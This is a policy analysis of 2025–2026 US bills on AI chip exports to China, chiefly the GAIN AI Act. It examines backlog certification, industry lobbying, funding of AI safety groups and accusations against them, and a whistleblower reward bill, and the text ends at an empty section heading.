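The startup and the university sign contracts within 15 business days. The American cloud company does not, so it loses its preference. The seller has sold 2,500 chips to Americans and has 7,500 left for Shanghai. Even if all the requests came on the last day of the notice period, this part has taken 30 business days, or six weeks, which seems tolerable for an order of this size.

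The backlog test is much harder to pass. Suppose a company in Texas ordered 4,000 of the seller's newer chips eight months ago and is still waiting, although the normal wait is six months. If the two models share a production line, the seller has a backlog of a comparable product and can't certify otherwise. BIS must then refuse the licence for all 7,500 chips, even though no American buyer wants them.

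If the normal wait is 12 months, the Texas order isn't late, so there is no backlog and the sale to Shanghai can probably go ahead. The bill could therefore impose anything from a short delay to a near-ban, depending on what BIS accepts as a normal wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), in a letter to senators written with the conservative think tank American Compass, said that in late 2024 buyers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips roughly 12 months ahead, and cited this as evidence of a shortage. But under the November bill, Nvidia could have said that a year was the normal wait for such chips.

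### Was there a shortage?

The main argument for the bill was that every chip sold to China was one that an American couldn't buy. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Transformer that demand for Nvidia chips had far exceeded supply since 2022, so any sales to China would have come at other customers' expense. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) said this could apply even to weaker chips like the H20, which needs the same scarce memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins a processor to its memory) as the chips Americans want. Some analysts expected packaging to remain a bottleneck through 2028.

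Nvidia said the bill was "trying to solve a problem that does not exist". It insisted that selling the H20 had no effect on its ability to supply other products. The Semiconductor Industry Association also said the bill wasn't needed to ensure enough chips for American data centers.

Huang had made this harder to believe by saying on an earnings call in August 2025 that everything was sold out, including the H100 and the H200. Nvidia later distinguished between buying chips and renting them from a cloud company. The distinction is fair, because a startup that can't rent an H100 may be facing a shortage of data centers rather than chips. The policy analyst Paul Triolo made a similar point and added that a wait of several months may be normal for advanced chips. Huang's remark is therefore weaker evidence than ARI's letter makes it seem, though unmet demand for rentals does give cloud companies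 a reason to order more chips.

Brian McGrail of the CAIS Action Fund gave the best answer to Nvidia, arguing that the H20 uses the same components and factories as the chips for American customers, so Nvidia could in theory make more Blackwells instead. If he is right, the two sides may have been talking about different chips. Nvidia can't turn H20s it has already made into Blackwells, so selling those to China takes little away from American customers, unless some of them would have bought H20s. But the memory and packaging for H20s that Nvidia hasn't started making could go to other products.

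Whether that matters depends on how full the factories are. Suppose a packaging line can handle 100,000 chips a month. If Americans want 90,000, selling 10,000 to China still leaves enough for them. If they want 110,000, the same sale increases their shortage from 10,000 to 20,000. Nvidia knew which case was closer to reality, while outsiders had to guess from its public statements.

ARI argued that the bill was harmless if Nvidia was right that it had plenty of chips for everyone, because the company could serve its American customers and then sell the rest to China. This is a good argument against Nvidia's claim that the bill would restrict competition worldwide, but it assumes that the licensing process works as intended. Under the September text, a seller with no real shortage could still lose its licence, because any order could count as a backlog and a competitor could hold up a sale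 by pretending to be interested.

### The industry's objections

Neuffer (2025), who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, sent congressional leaders a list of complaints on 5 September. He said that no company could safely make the required certification, and that BIS would therefore refuse licences for a wide range of chips. The revised bill addressed most of his complaints.

| Neuffer's complaint | September amendment | November Senate bill |
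|---|---|---|
| Normal production time could count as a backlog | Backlog not defined | Only a documented order that is late by normal standards |
| Any American could block a sale by showing interest | Preference for any American who asked to buy | Buyer must act within 15 business days |
| Sellers would have to publish confidential details | Notice had to state price and quantity | Prices, customers and contract terms can stay private |
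| Over 140 more countries would face restrictions | Licence needed for all but three groups of countries | Licence needed only for countries of concern and their companies |
| The rule would cover gaming chips | No exemption | Exempt unless meant for data centers |
| Companies couldn't move chips internally | No exemption | Exempt if made only for the company's own use |
| Performance limits would become outdated | Fixed limits | BIS can add new ones after 36 months |

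The bill's industry critics shaped its text even though they wanted to kill it. Seven changes closely follow what one letter asked for. The sponsors may have noticed some of the problems it raised themselves, since a bill that regulates backlogs has to define a backlog. But the changes are still better evidence of influence than anything safety groups can point to in either bill.

Banks, however, said on 23 October that the changes had made the bill "stronger in a lot of ways", according to Bloomberg Government's *Senator Bucking Nvidia Opposition Tightens AI Chip Export Bill* (2025). In some ways he was right. The September text covered only exports to or within certain countries, so a Chinese company might have avoided it by using a subsidiary elsewhere. The November bill also covers subsidiaries elsewhere if their parent company is in a covered country, as BIS's 2023 rules did. It also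 defines the covered countries more clearly. The September text had left the Director of National Intelligence to identify some of them, namely those that hosted, or planned to host, an adversary's military or intelligence base.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025) on 31 October. It is very similar to the Senate bill, but it gives American buyers 15 days to ask for chips instead of 15 business days and leaves out the provision that lets sellers keep prices and customers private.

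Both new bills also included an exemption that American cloud companies might want. It would let a "trusted United States person" send chips to its own data centers in most other countries without the usual licences. To qualify, a company would have to secure its chips against diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States and pass an annual audit or attest that it complied. Investors based in countries of concern could own no more than 10% of it. Neuffer's letter hadn't asked for this exemption, which would matter most to companies that run data centers around the world.

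### Which version did the Senate pass?

The Senate voted on 9 October, two weeks before Banks described the changes, and almost certainly passed something close to the September text. ITI (2025), a trade group for technology companies, said the Senate's package of amendments contained an earlier version of GAIN, filed under a lower number than Banks and Warren's 2 September amendment. Mondaq describes the provision that passed as requiring a "Certification of Priority for United States Customers", the heading used in the September text. Shortly before the vote, Transformer still described the test for foreign military bases, which the November bill drops.

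CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* argued after the vote that the bill would bring back key features of the Diffusion Rule. That is partly fair to the September text, which would have required a licence for chips going to most of the world but didn't include the Diffusion Rule's caps on how many chips each country could buy. The comparison is much weaker for the November bill. Allen's comments show that CSIS had no single view on whether selling chips to China harms other buyers.

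One of ARI's claims was also misleading under the September text. In its letter, ARI told senators that the act placed no restrictions on exports to partners and allies. This was true of the priority rule, which applied only to embargoed countries and countries of concern. But exporting the chips to a friendly country outside the three exempt groups would still have required a licence.

ITI worried about the extra work for BIS, which was already short of staff. This objection was strong in September but became somewhat weaker in November, when the sponsors cut the number of countries to which exports needed a licence and created the exemption for trusted companies.

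Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that the government should focus on clean energy for AI, on attracting engineers and on promoting innovation. Congress could do all of this and still pass GAIN. But the energy point is a problem for the bill's supporters, because a company without enough electricity can't use more chips, however early it can buy them.

### What the safety groups did

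ARI was the most visible supporter from the safety side. In MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, the group responds to a draft that already contained GAIN. Its letter with American Compass came on 9 September, five days after Senator Roger Wicker, the chair of the Armed Services Committee, had proposed adding the priority rule to the defense bill, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The two groups asked senators to keep the provision and requested no changes to its text, so the letter could at most have helped GAIN stay in the bill over the next month.

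The letter calls computing power the "jet fuel" of innovation and asks Congress to protect America's lead in AI. It barely mentions the dangers of AI. Safety groups had adopted Banks's argument, and McGrail described the act to Transformer as "America First, for AI".

The priority rule would do little to slow AI development overall. If chips are scarce, a chip that doesn't go to a Chinese company goes to an American one, so the world's computing power for training AI doesn't change. If chips aren't scarce, most sales to China go ahead. A safety advocate who didn't expect an American lead to make the world safer could still support the rule as a precedent for restricting Nvidia. In *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* (MacKenzie), ARI's president, Brad Carson, gave the simpler reason that if Americans want their labs to develop the best AI, they should sell chips to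 those labs first.

That statement accompanied a second letter, from a group of national security experts, in the week that Trump met President Xi Jinping. The signers included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser; Stewart Baker, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security; and David Feith and Chris McGuire, both formerly of the National Security Council. Carson and Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass, also signed. Most of these people would count as China hawks. ARI may have helped bring them together, but it didn't say in its announcement who organized the letter. The letter came about a week after Banks described his changes, so it can't have caused them.

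One phrase in the November bill might come from the first letter. The September version would only have required sellers to certify that they "cannot foresee" a backlog. The November version would require them to base this on what they know, including anything they have told investors. ARI's main evidence against Nvidia was that Huang's statements to investors contradicted the company's public statements about the bill. Under the new wording, a remark on an earnings call could count against a licence application.

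This is the best sign of ARI's influence on the text, but it isn't very strong. Newspapers had reported Huang's remark, so Banks's staff could easily have had the same idea on their own. The same sentence also helped the industry, because it would have required sellers to foresee only what they reasonably could, given what they knew.

Otherwise the bill contains nothing that only a safety advocate would want. It doesn't require anyone to report large training runs or test a model before release. The rule that trusted companies must keep at least half their computing power in the United States could make AI easier to regulate, but it suits Banks's agenda just as well.

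When Transformer wrote about the bill, none of the leading AI developers had taken a formal public position on it, even though they stood to get more chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did openly support export controls. Chris MacKenzie of ARI thought the companies were afraid that Nvidia would move them to the back of the line for chips. If he was right, groups like ARI were useful because they don't buy chips and could say publicly what Nvidia's customers wouldn't.

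### From the Senate vote to the final bill

The White House opposed the provision before the Senate voted. By 26 September, David Sacks was urging Republican senators to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted to sell large numbers of American chips worldwide, and it had recently made deals on sales to China that GAIN could have disrupted. Sacks argued that keeping Chinese companies dependent on American chips mattered more than limiting sales. But he also warned that China was rapidly becoming less dependent on them, so it is unclear how long the dependence would have lasted anyway.

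Nvidia was also lobbying hard against GAIN, which it compared to the Diffusion Rule, a policy it blamed on "doomer science fiction". Neither Nvidia nor Sacks got the provision out of the Senate's defense bill. According to Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the Senate took up the defense bill on 4 September and passed it by 77 to 20 on 9 October. None of the final-day amendments described on the site would have removed GAIN. Its opponents may have wanted to avoid a vote in which Republicans had to choose between the White House and a provision that promised to put Americans first.

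Bloomberg Law's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) called the Senate vote a setback for the industry. But the House had passed its own defense bill a month earlier without GAIN, so negotiators could drop the measure by accepting the House's position, without any member having to vote against it.

By December, supporters had gained one powerful ally, Microsoft. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) describes an industry split over the bill, which Microsoft supported and Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed. Microsoft buys large numbers of chips and runs data centers in many countries, so it had a clear interest in both the priority rule and the exemption for trusted companies.

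Two people familiar with the talks told Nextgov/FCW that GAIN wouldn't be in the final bill, and the agreement that negotiators released in early December left it out. The negotiators did include restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology, showing they were willing to pass measures aimed at China. Lawfare notes that the 1,259-page law also has a whole title on AI and other emerging technologies, so GAIN's subject wasn't the problem either.

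Opposition from a White House adviser and the world's leading AI chipmaker is by far the most likely reason GAIN was left out. Still, a provision can drop out of a bill this size without anyone fighting it, and the negotiators left out many others, including renewals of two cybersecurity programs, according to MeriTalk. It is less clear which opponent mattered more. Huang had already persuaded Trump on the H20 and may have partly shaped the administration's position in the autumn. But Sacks wanted to sell American chips widely and would probably have disliked the bill even without Nvidia's influence.

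The removal also suggests limits to the safety groups' influence. They put most of their effort into the Senate, where GAIN needed the least help because Banks, Warren and Wicker already supported it, and it passed there. A few leaders then settled the final text in private, with the White House against GAIN, and the safety groups and their more hawkish allies couldn't save it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the campaign raised GAIN's chance of reaching the negotiations from 75% to 80%, and GAIN then had a 25% chance of surviving them, the campaign raised GAIN's overall chance of becoming law from about 19% to 20%.

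### The H200 decision and the January rule

In the same month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20 that had started the argument. If GAIN had become law first, Nvidia would have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the H200 or comparable chips, less than four months after Huang told investors that the H200 was sold out. It might have done so by treating long waits as normal, but Huang's remark would have been an obvious problem.

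BIS published its rule for these sales in January 2026 and required exporters to certify that there is enough supply for the United States. In a press release for the AI OVERWATCH Act, the successor bill to GAIN, the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) claims that the rule incorporated GAIN's "core principles." Banks had an incentive to say so, since the claim let him present GAIN's defeat as a partial success and his next bill as a continuation of the president's policy.

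The BIS rule's promise that Americans have enough chips is close to GAIN's test for a backlog. But GAIN would also have let American buyers check the promise, because the seller would have had to offer them the chips before exporting them. Outsiders have a much harder time disputing a company's statement about its own supply, as the argument over the H20 had shown. BIS can also change its rule without asking Congress, as it did when it abandoned the Diffusion Rule in May 2025.

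The administration also used the certification for a different purpose, making it a condition of sales it had already decided to allow, whereas Banks had wanted it to obstruct sales that he thought should mostly not happen. The administration may have taken the idea from GAIN, perhaps to answer the complaint that Americans would go short of chips. If so, Banks and Warren deserve most of the credit. ARI had repeated that complaint throughout the autumn, but so had the bill's sponsors, and a White House about to approve H200 sales would have expected to hear it from the sponsors.

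## The charge that AI safety groups were behind the bills

The strongest claims that AI safety groups were behind the chip bills came from the bills' opponents. Nvidia blamed "doomers", its word for people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. White House adviser David Sacks endorsed a post that blamed President Trump's political opponents. Accusations made during a lobbying fight are poor evidence of who wrote a bill, but anyone can check part of the charge against records of grants, fellowships and lobbying.

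### "Doomer science fiction"

Two days after Senators Banks and Warren filed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment in September 2025, Nvidia said that the AI Diffusion Rule had been "based on doomer science fiction" and that "pundits" were "feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" (Tom's Hardware, *'Doomer science fiction'*, 2025). The same week, it called GAIN "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule" (Tom's Hardware, 2025). Together, the statements linked a conservative Republican's bill to people who fear runaway AI. By 9 September, when The New York Times (2025) covered the fight, Nvidia was applying the "doomer" label directly to GAIN's supporters.

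In January 2025, Nvidia had opened its case against the Diffusion Rule with a different argument, that the government had "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design and sell computers. That argument works well against a Democratic administration's rule but is harder to use against a bill from Banks, a Republican, which may be why invoking doomers became more useful to Nvidia in September.

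The doomer label is mostly aimed at effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how their money or work can do the most good. Some concluded that preventing a catastrophe caused by AI was among the best uses of their money and work, and became early funders of AI safety work.

Nvidia's description fits the Diffusion Rule better than it fits GAIN. Some Biden officials had grown more worried about very powerful AI before they wrote the rule, whereas GAIN contained nothing that only a safety advocate would want.

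Banks answered that he didn't see how anyone could oppose the amendment, and that keeping chips from America's enemies was as "America First" as a policy could be. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that the highest-end chips should go to US companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, which Huang had called "detrimental" to the country. Huang said he didn't recall the remark, according to Eastland.

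### The post that Sacks endorsed

In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee was about to vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would give Congress a say over some chip sales. Sacks shared an X post whose author claimed that the bill would weaken Trump's position against China and blamed "several notable Never Trumpers and Obama/Biden former staffers" for orchestrating it. Sacks added the word "Correct", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. He may have been endorsing the whole post or only the argument about the president's powers.

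This charge differed from Nvidia's, because someone can have worked for Biden, or dislike Trump, without worrying about AI. Former Biden officials did support limits on chip sales, and one of them, Chris McGuire, had signed a letter supporting GAIN the previous autumn. But so had Matt Pottinger and David Feith, who had both worked for Trump.

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the committee and wrote the bill, presented it as a continuation of Trump's own limits on chip sales. He told Sacks that it was Sacks's prerogative to recommend H200 sales to China, but added, "I advise the opposite." Mast didn't address the claim about who was behind the bill in that reply, but he later said that his revised text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration. If so, Trump's officials had helped with a bill that his adviser's post attributed to his enemies. Representative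 Bill Huizenga, the House sponsor of the Chip Security Act, countered that people were "literally being paid" to oppose Mast's bill, though Roll Call reported no evidence for that either.

### Effective altruists as friends and enemies of China

James Erwin of Americans for Tax Reform goes further than Nvidia. In *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, he claims that the movement's donors have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on think tanks and congressional fellows to slow American AI. He doesn't mention a chip bill, and the bills fit his argument poorly, since they would limit what Chinese companies can buy. *Jacobin* had accused the same movement of stoking tensions with China by promoting chip controls.

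An older version of the charge is about profit. In 2023, Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* drew on a Politico investigation to argue that fear of AI benefited Silicon Valley investors, because licensing AI developers would protect the leading companies from smaller rivals.

Critics accuse effective altruists both of working for a Chinese victory and of provoking China on purpose, charges that are hard to reconcile. They agree much more that a donor network exists than on what its donors want. The largest figure for the network's money comes from Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a partisan report that describes AI safety donors as part of a Democratic political operation. The report counts $5.9 billion already spent and another $37.8 billion in public commitments, so only about 14% of the total has been spent. It also includes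 left-of-center causes that have nothing to do with chips. The relevant figure for the bills is the much smaller amount that reached people working on export controls.

### Who paid the advocates and researchers

Most of the money with a clear link to the bills came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are its main funders, partly through their foundation, Good Ventures.

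The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which proposed ping-based location checks for chips, received at least three grants. Open Philanthropy recommended $2.9 million for staff salaries and other costs, apparently in January 2024, and added $828,049 that April (Open Philanthropy, 2024). IAPS published its location paper the same month, so the money was helping to pay its staff when the paper came out.

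In April 2025, the foundation recommended a much larger grant of $11.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025). Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the next month, too soon for the new money to have had much effect on his text, though it could have paid for work on the later drafts. The three grants total about $15.3 million. IAPS may also have received $572,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn in 2025 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Longterm Wiki's *Grant*, a machine-compiled record, is marked as only partly confirmed.

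A small grant from March 2025 reveals more about what the foundation wanted. The foundation gave the Institute for Security and Technology $240,597 to "develop and build support for" proposals to improve enforcement of chip export controls, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025). It classified the grant under potential risks from advanced AI. A safety donor was paying people to build support for better export enforcement two months before the Chip Security Act appeared. But the planned work was on cooperation between agencies, and the grant description doesn't mention location checks.

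Open Philanthropy had also published its own list of policy ideas, which recommended security features on advanced chips. It suggested using them to check compliance with export controls, monitor what chips were doing, limit their use, or even shut them down remotely in an emergency. The May 2025 bill required only the first of these, which China hawks also wanted. The list supports critics' suspicion that some advocates of location checks would eventually like much stronger controls, but it doesn't show that the bill's sponsors agreed with those advocates.

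Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the most visible AI safety group supporting GAIN, received $3 million over two years from Open Philanthropy. Longterm Wiki also lists the Omidyar Network and Inclusive Abundance Action as funders and says ARI takes no corporate money, but nobody seems to have verified the entry. If the entry is right, Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* was wrong to call ARI a lobbying group for the AI industry. ARI's president, Brad Carson, had made that mistake easier by calling chips the "jet engine" of American AI.

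Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given tens of millions of dollars to AI and biosecurity researchers at think tanks including RAND, CSET and CNAS. That sum covers far more than chips, so it doesn't show who paid for the CNAS work on governable chips. A full account of the money would also include the CAIS Action Fund and the Institute for Progress. These organizations share people, so a grant to one may have helped the others. IAPS's *Compute Policy* page, for example, features Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress as an expert and notes that he also worked with CNAS to turn ideas about chips into policy proposals.

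The foundation's influence on the earlier controls is easier to measure. It gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the center's funding at the time, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first big funding round in early 2021, around the time Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan moved from CSET to the Biden administration. Matheny hired Buchanan under a law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university.

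Critics call the arrangement a conflict of interest. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The Washington Examiner itself noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, which had reportedly grown to around $500 million, to his charity.

### Fellows in Congress and at BIS

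The most concrete evidence for the charge concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology experts in temporary government positions. Nonprofits can pay these fellows' salaries while they work for Congress or the administration. Horizon began with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, and Good Ventures gave it another $11.8 million in 2023. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

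One of those fellows worked for Banks before he and Warren proposed GAIN together. During the fellowship, the two senators' staffs worked together on letters about Nvidia's relationship with China and its alleged use of gaps in the export rules. Banks's office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Another fellow worked for the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which later approved both the AI OVERWATCH Act and the rewritten Chip Security Act. Horizon credited her in its profile with "supporting export controls". A third, at BIS, studied how export controls might reduce the combined risks of AI and biology, a subject much closer to the concerns of safety advocates than to rivalry with China. Both received offers to stay in government. The newspaper didn't name any fellow in the offices of Cotton, Huizenga or Foster, so this evidence supports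 the charge more strongly for GAIN than for the Chip Security Act.

Horizon says that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for their views, and lets their host offices direct their work. Someone close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism. But Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, sees a conflict of interest when fellows work on policies that matter to their funders. Both points can be right, because a fellow may do what a senator asks while a donor, by choosing which program to fund, helps decide which experts are available to the senator.

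GAIN would be a poor test of AI safety groups' influence, because Banks was already a China hawk and Warren had her own complaints about big companies. The fellow could have supplied technical skill without changing what either wanted, for example by explaining why a limit on memory bandwidth would catch the H20. The September text also had obvious drafting problems, including no definition of the backlog on which the whole system depended, which suggests that any expert help with the text was limited.

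### Nvidia's lobbying and the safety groups'

Nvidia spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times the $640,000 it spent in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*. Banks's $5 million figure was roughly Nvidia's total for the year on all subjects. His claim about the lobbyists was better supported, since Nvidia had 34 of them in 2025, up from four in 2022, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

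The company's filing for the last quarter of 2025 reports $1.44 million and lists the Chip Security Act and the annual defense bill, as Quiver Quantitative noted. Negotiators dropped GAIN from the defense bill that quarter. But the filing also lists quantum computing, energy, competition policy and research, and doesn't show how much was spent on each issue.

Nvidia reported $1.25 million in lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and $2.15 million for the third, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). POGO's totals are higher, at $6 million for 2025 and $6.04 million for the first nine months of 2026.

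The only available figure for ARI is much less reliable. Longterm Wiki puts its lobbying spending at $2.1 million but doesn't say what period that covers. If it covers one year, ARI spent about 40% as much as Nvidia did in 2025, which is a lot for an advocacy group founded in 2023. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar and a former chief economist of the Senate homeland security committee as ARI lobbyists.

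Including Anthropic changes the comparison considerably. It lobbied on GAIN in the third quarter of 2025, the first in which it spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Like the other leading developers, it had taken no formal public position on the bill that autumn. Lobbying filings don't show which side a company took on a bill, but Anthropic's public support for export controls makes opposition unlikely.

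A year later, Anthropic spent $2.11 million in a quarter, almost as much as Nvidia, and its filing included the AI OVERWATCH Act. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Nvidia uses a tax-law definition of lobbying and Anthropic uses the one in the Lobbying Disclosure Act. Still, the safety side was no longer badly outspent by late 2026 if Anthropic counts as a safety advocate, but if it counts as a company that buys chips and competes with Chinese developers, Nvidia still far outspent the advocacy groups.

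Lobbying reports also leave out much of each side's effort. The $11.5 million grant to IAPS comes to $5.75 million a year, more than Nvidia reported spending on lobbying in 2025, but it supports research on many subjects, and most of that work isn't lobbying. Nvidia's total leaves out Huang's access to Trump and the $1.8 million that the Semiconductor Industry Association spent in 2025. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, sits on the association's board, and a former association official told CBS News that it ended up "echoing what Nvidia was saying". According to two people familiar with the contacts, Teter sometimes called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the head of BIS several times a day. No safety group appears to have had comparable access to the officials who decide on chip exports.

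### What these ties can show

The records support a modest version of the charge. Safety donors paid for research on location checks, for efforts to improve chip export enforcement, and for a program that placed an expert in Banks's office. Their funding gave the advocates staff with time to study a technical problem and some access to the people who write laws. The network Nvidia described was real, but Nvidia was wrong if it meant that fear of AI was needed to explain the bills.

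Access doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The Semiconductor Industry Association's political committee gave $2,500 to Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee. The association was fighting tighter export controls, but Meeks praised Mast's bill and wished it had banned H200 sales outright. If we can't predict how Meeks will act from a chip industry donation, we also can't infer from a fellow's salary how Banks would have acted without the fellow. Sacks could face the same kind of accusation. According to Issue One, he and his investment firm still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies while he was advising Trump on AI, but he may simply have believed that selling chips abroad was good policy.

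Showing that a donor's money changed GAIN would require evidence that the fellow proposed a clause Banks's other staff would have left out, or persuaded Banks to pursue a bill he would not otherwise have pursued. Banks's silence is consistent with either possibility, and also with the fellow having spent the year on other work.

### Did the doomer label cost Republican votes?

The groups could have hurt the bills simply by supporting them. A Republican senator who likes a bill against selling chips to China might still hesitate if a colleague calls it the project of a Biden donor's foundation. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said that effective altruism's name "definitely has a lot of baggage at this point", The Next Web reported.

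Even a small effect of this kind could cancel out the benefit of a campaign. The invented campaign described earlier raised GAIN's chance of reaching the final negotiations from 75% to 80%, and so its chance of becoming law from 18.75% to 20%. If the groups' reputation also reduced the bill's chance of surviving the negotiations from 25% to 23%, its chance of becoming law would have been 18.4%, slightly lower than if the groups had stayed away.

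The votes show little sign of such a loss. The Senate passed the defense bill with GAIN included a month after Nvidia's doomer campaign began. The 77–20 vote was on the whole defense bill, though Civitas Institute describes it as a vote to include GAIN, so it shows only that the label didn't get GAIN removed at that stage. The committee vote on the AI OVERWATCH Act is better evidence because members were voting on that bill alone. The bill passed 42 to 2, with one member voting present, a week after Sacks endorsed the post about Never Trumpers. Fifteen Republicans had joined Mast as co-sponsors.

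Republicans Andy Barr and Rich McCormick cast the two votes against the bill and didn't explain them at the meeting. Darrell Issa, the Republican who voted present, worried that Congress would become a regulator and that its reviews could delay chip production. Even if the accusation influenced all three, it had very little effect on the result.

Republicans also had reasons to oppose GAIN that didn't depend on who supported it. The free-market group Americans for Prosperity called the bill "protectionism dressed up as national security" in *GAIN or Lose act?*. It would presumably have objected to a rule on whom Nvidia must serve first even if no safety group had existed. The White House's stated objections, as Akin summarized them, were about trade.

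A backlash could also have mattered most in the White House. GAIN was dropped in private negotiations, so the label could have done serious damage by influencing only a few people. Sacks's endorsement of the January post suggests that he was receptive to claims about who was behind a chip bill, and he might have fought GAIN harder if he believed doomers had written it. But he already wanted to sell more chips abroad, and nobody has produced evidence that he cared more about who supported the bill than about its effect on sales.

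The groups are responsible for a backlash only if it would have been smaller without them. Nvidia made its "doomer science fiction" remark five days before ARI and American Compass sent their letter to senators, and it could cite the Diffusion Rule whether or not ARI supported GAIN. If the groups had stayed quiet, Nvidia might have had fewer examples to cite, but the years of grants to think tanks and fellows would still have happened.

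The accusation probably lost force during 2026. Sacks had left his White House job by June, when Ma (2026) reported on his latest dispute in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. Lau and colleagues describe how the scandal over Huang's affair that autumn led both parties to criticize how the administration had policed chip sales. After that, a Republican who wanted tighter controls could talk about Nvidia's own conduct and had little need to answer questions about effective altruism.

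## Two comparison bills: whistleblower rewards and congressional review of chip sales

Donors and fellowships gave safety groups access to Congress. Two other chip bills help show when that access mattered, because their origins are easier to trace. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in April 2025, a month before Cotton's bill, to reward people who report illegal exports. Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act that December to give Congress a chance to block chip sales to China. IAPS had asked for something like the Rounds–Warner bill four weeks before it was introduced, whereas Mast took his main idea from the law on arms sales.

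### How the rewards would work

A clerk at a distributor in Malaysia may know that a shipment is going on to China, but has little reason to risk a job by telling an American agency. BIS is unlikely to find out by itself. In mid-2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025). The whistleblower bill would offer the clerk a reward for reporting the shipment.

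The Senate replaced the bill's entire text before passing it in May 2026. Congress.wiki's *Record* (2026) reproduces the new version. The Commerce Department would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports or adapt an existing one. People could report anonymously, but might have to identify themselves to collect an award. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation.

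Anyone whose information led to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of what the government collected. The information would have to be new to the department and given under penalty of perjury. Foreign citizens would qualify too, which matters because so many resellers are abroad. An employee who proved retaliation in court would get the job back, legal costs and double the lost pay. The bill mentions AI chips only in its title and opening findings, and the rewards would apply to any breach of the export rules.

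The awards could be very large. In February 2026 BIS fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary, according to Fortune (2026). If an insider's report had led to that fine under this bill, the award would have been between $25.2 million and $75.6 million. But if BIS fined a shell company in Malaysia $20 million and its owners disappeared without paying, the person who reported them would get nothing. Grunewald considers this the most serious drawback, though he notes that many of the companies involved, including large server makers, have assets in the United States.

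A company's compliance and audit staff, who are among the people most likely to notice a violation, generally couldn't collect an award unless they had first reported it to a supervisor or a senior compliance officer and then waited 120 days.

Fines that resulted from whistleblowers' information would go into an Export Compliance Accountability Fund, which would pay for the awards and for running the program. Grunewald argued that BIS's existing penalties, with a median of $13 million a year since 1996, would be enough to get the program started. But the text the Senate passed would keep fines from all other cases out of the fund, so BIS would have to cover the early costs from its own budget.

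Later, the fund could have more money than BIS needed for the program. In the Applied Materials example, $176 million to $227 million would remain after the award, compared with a BIS budget of $191 million in 2025. Once BIS had paid all outstanding awards, it could spend the rest on enforcement generally, and anything left at the end of the year would go to the Treasury. IAPS's *Issue Brief* warned that this would give BIS a reason to pursue fines for the revenue.

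### Where the idea came from

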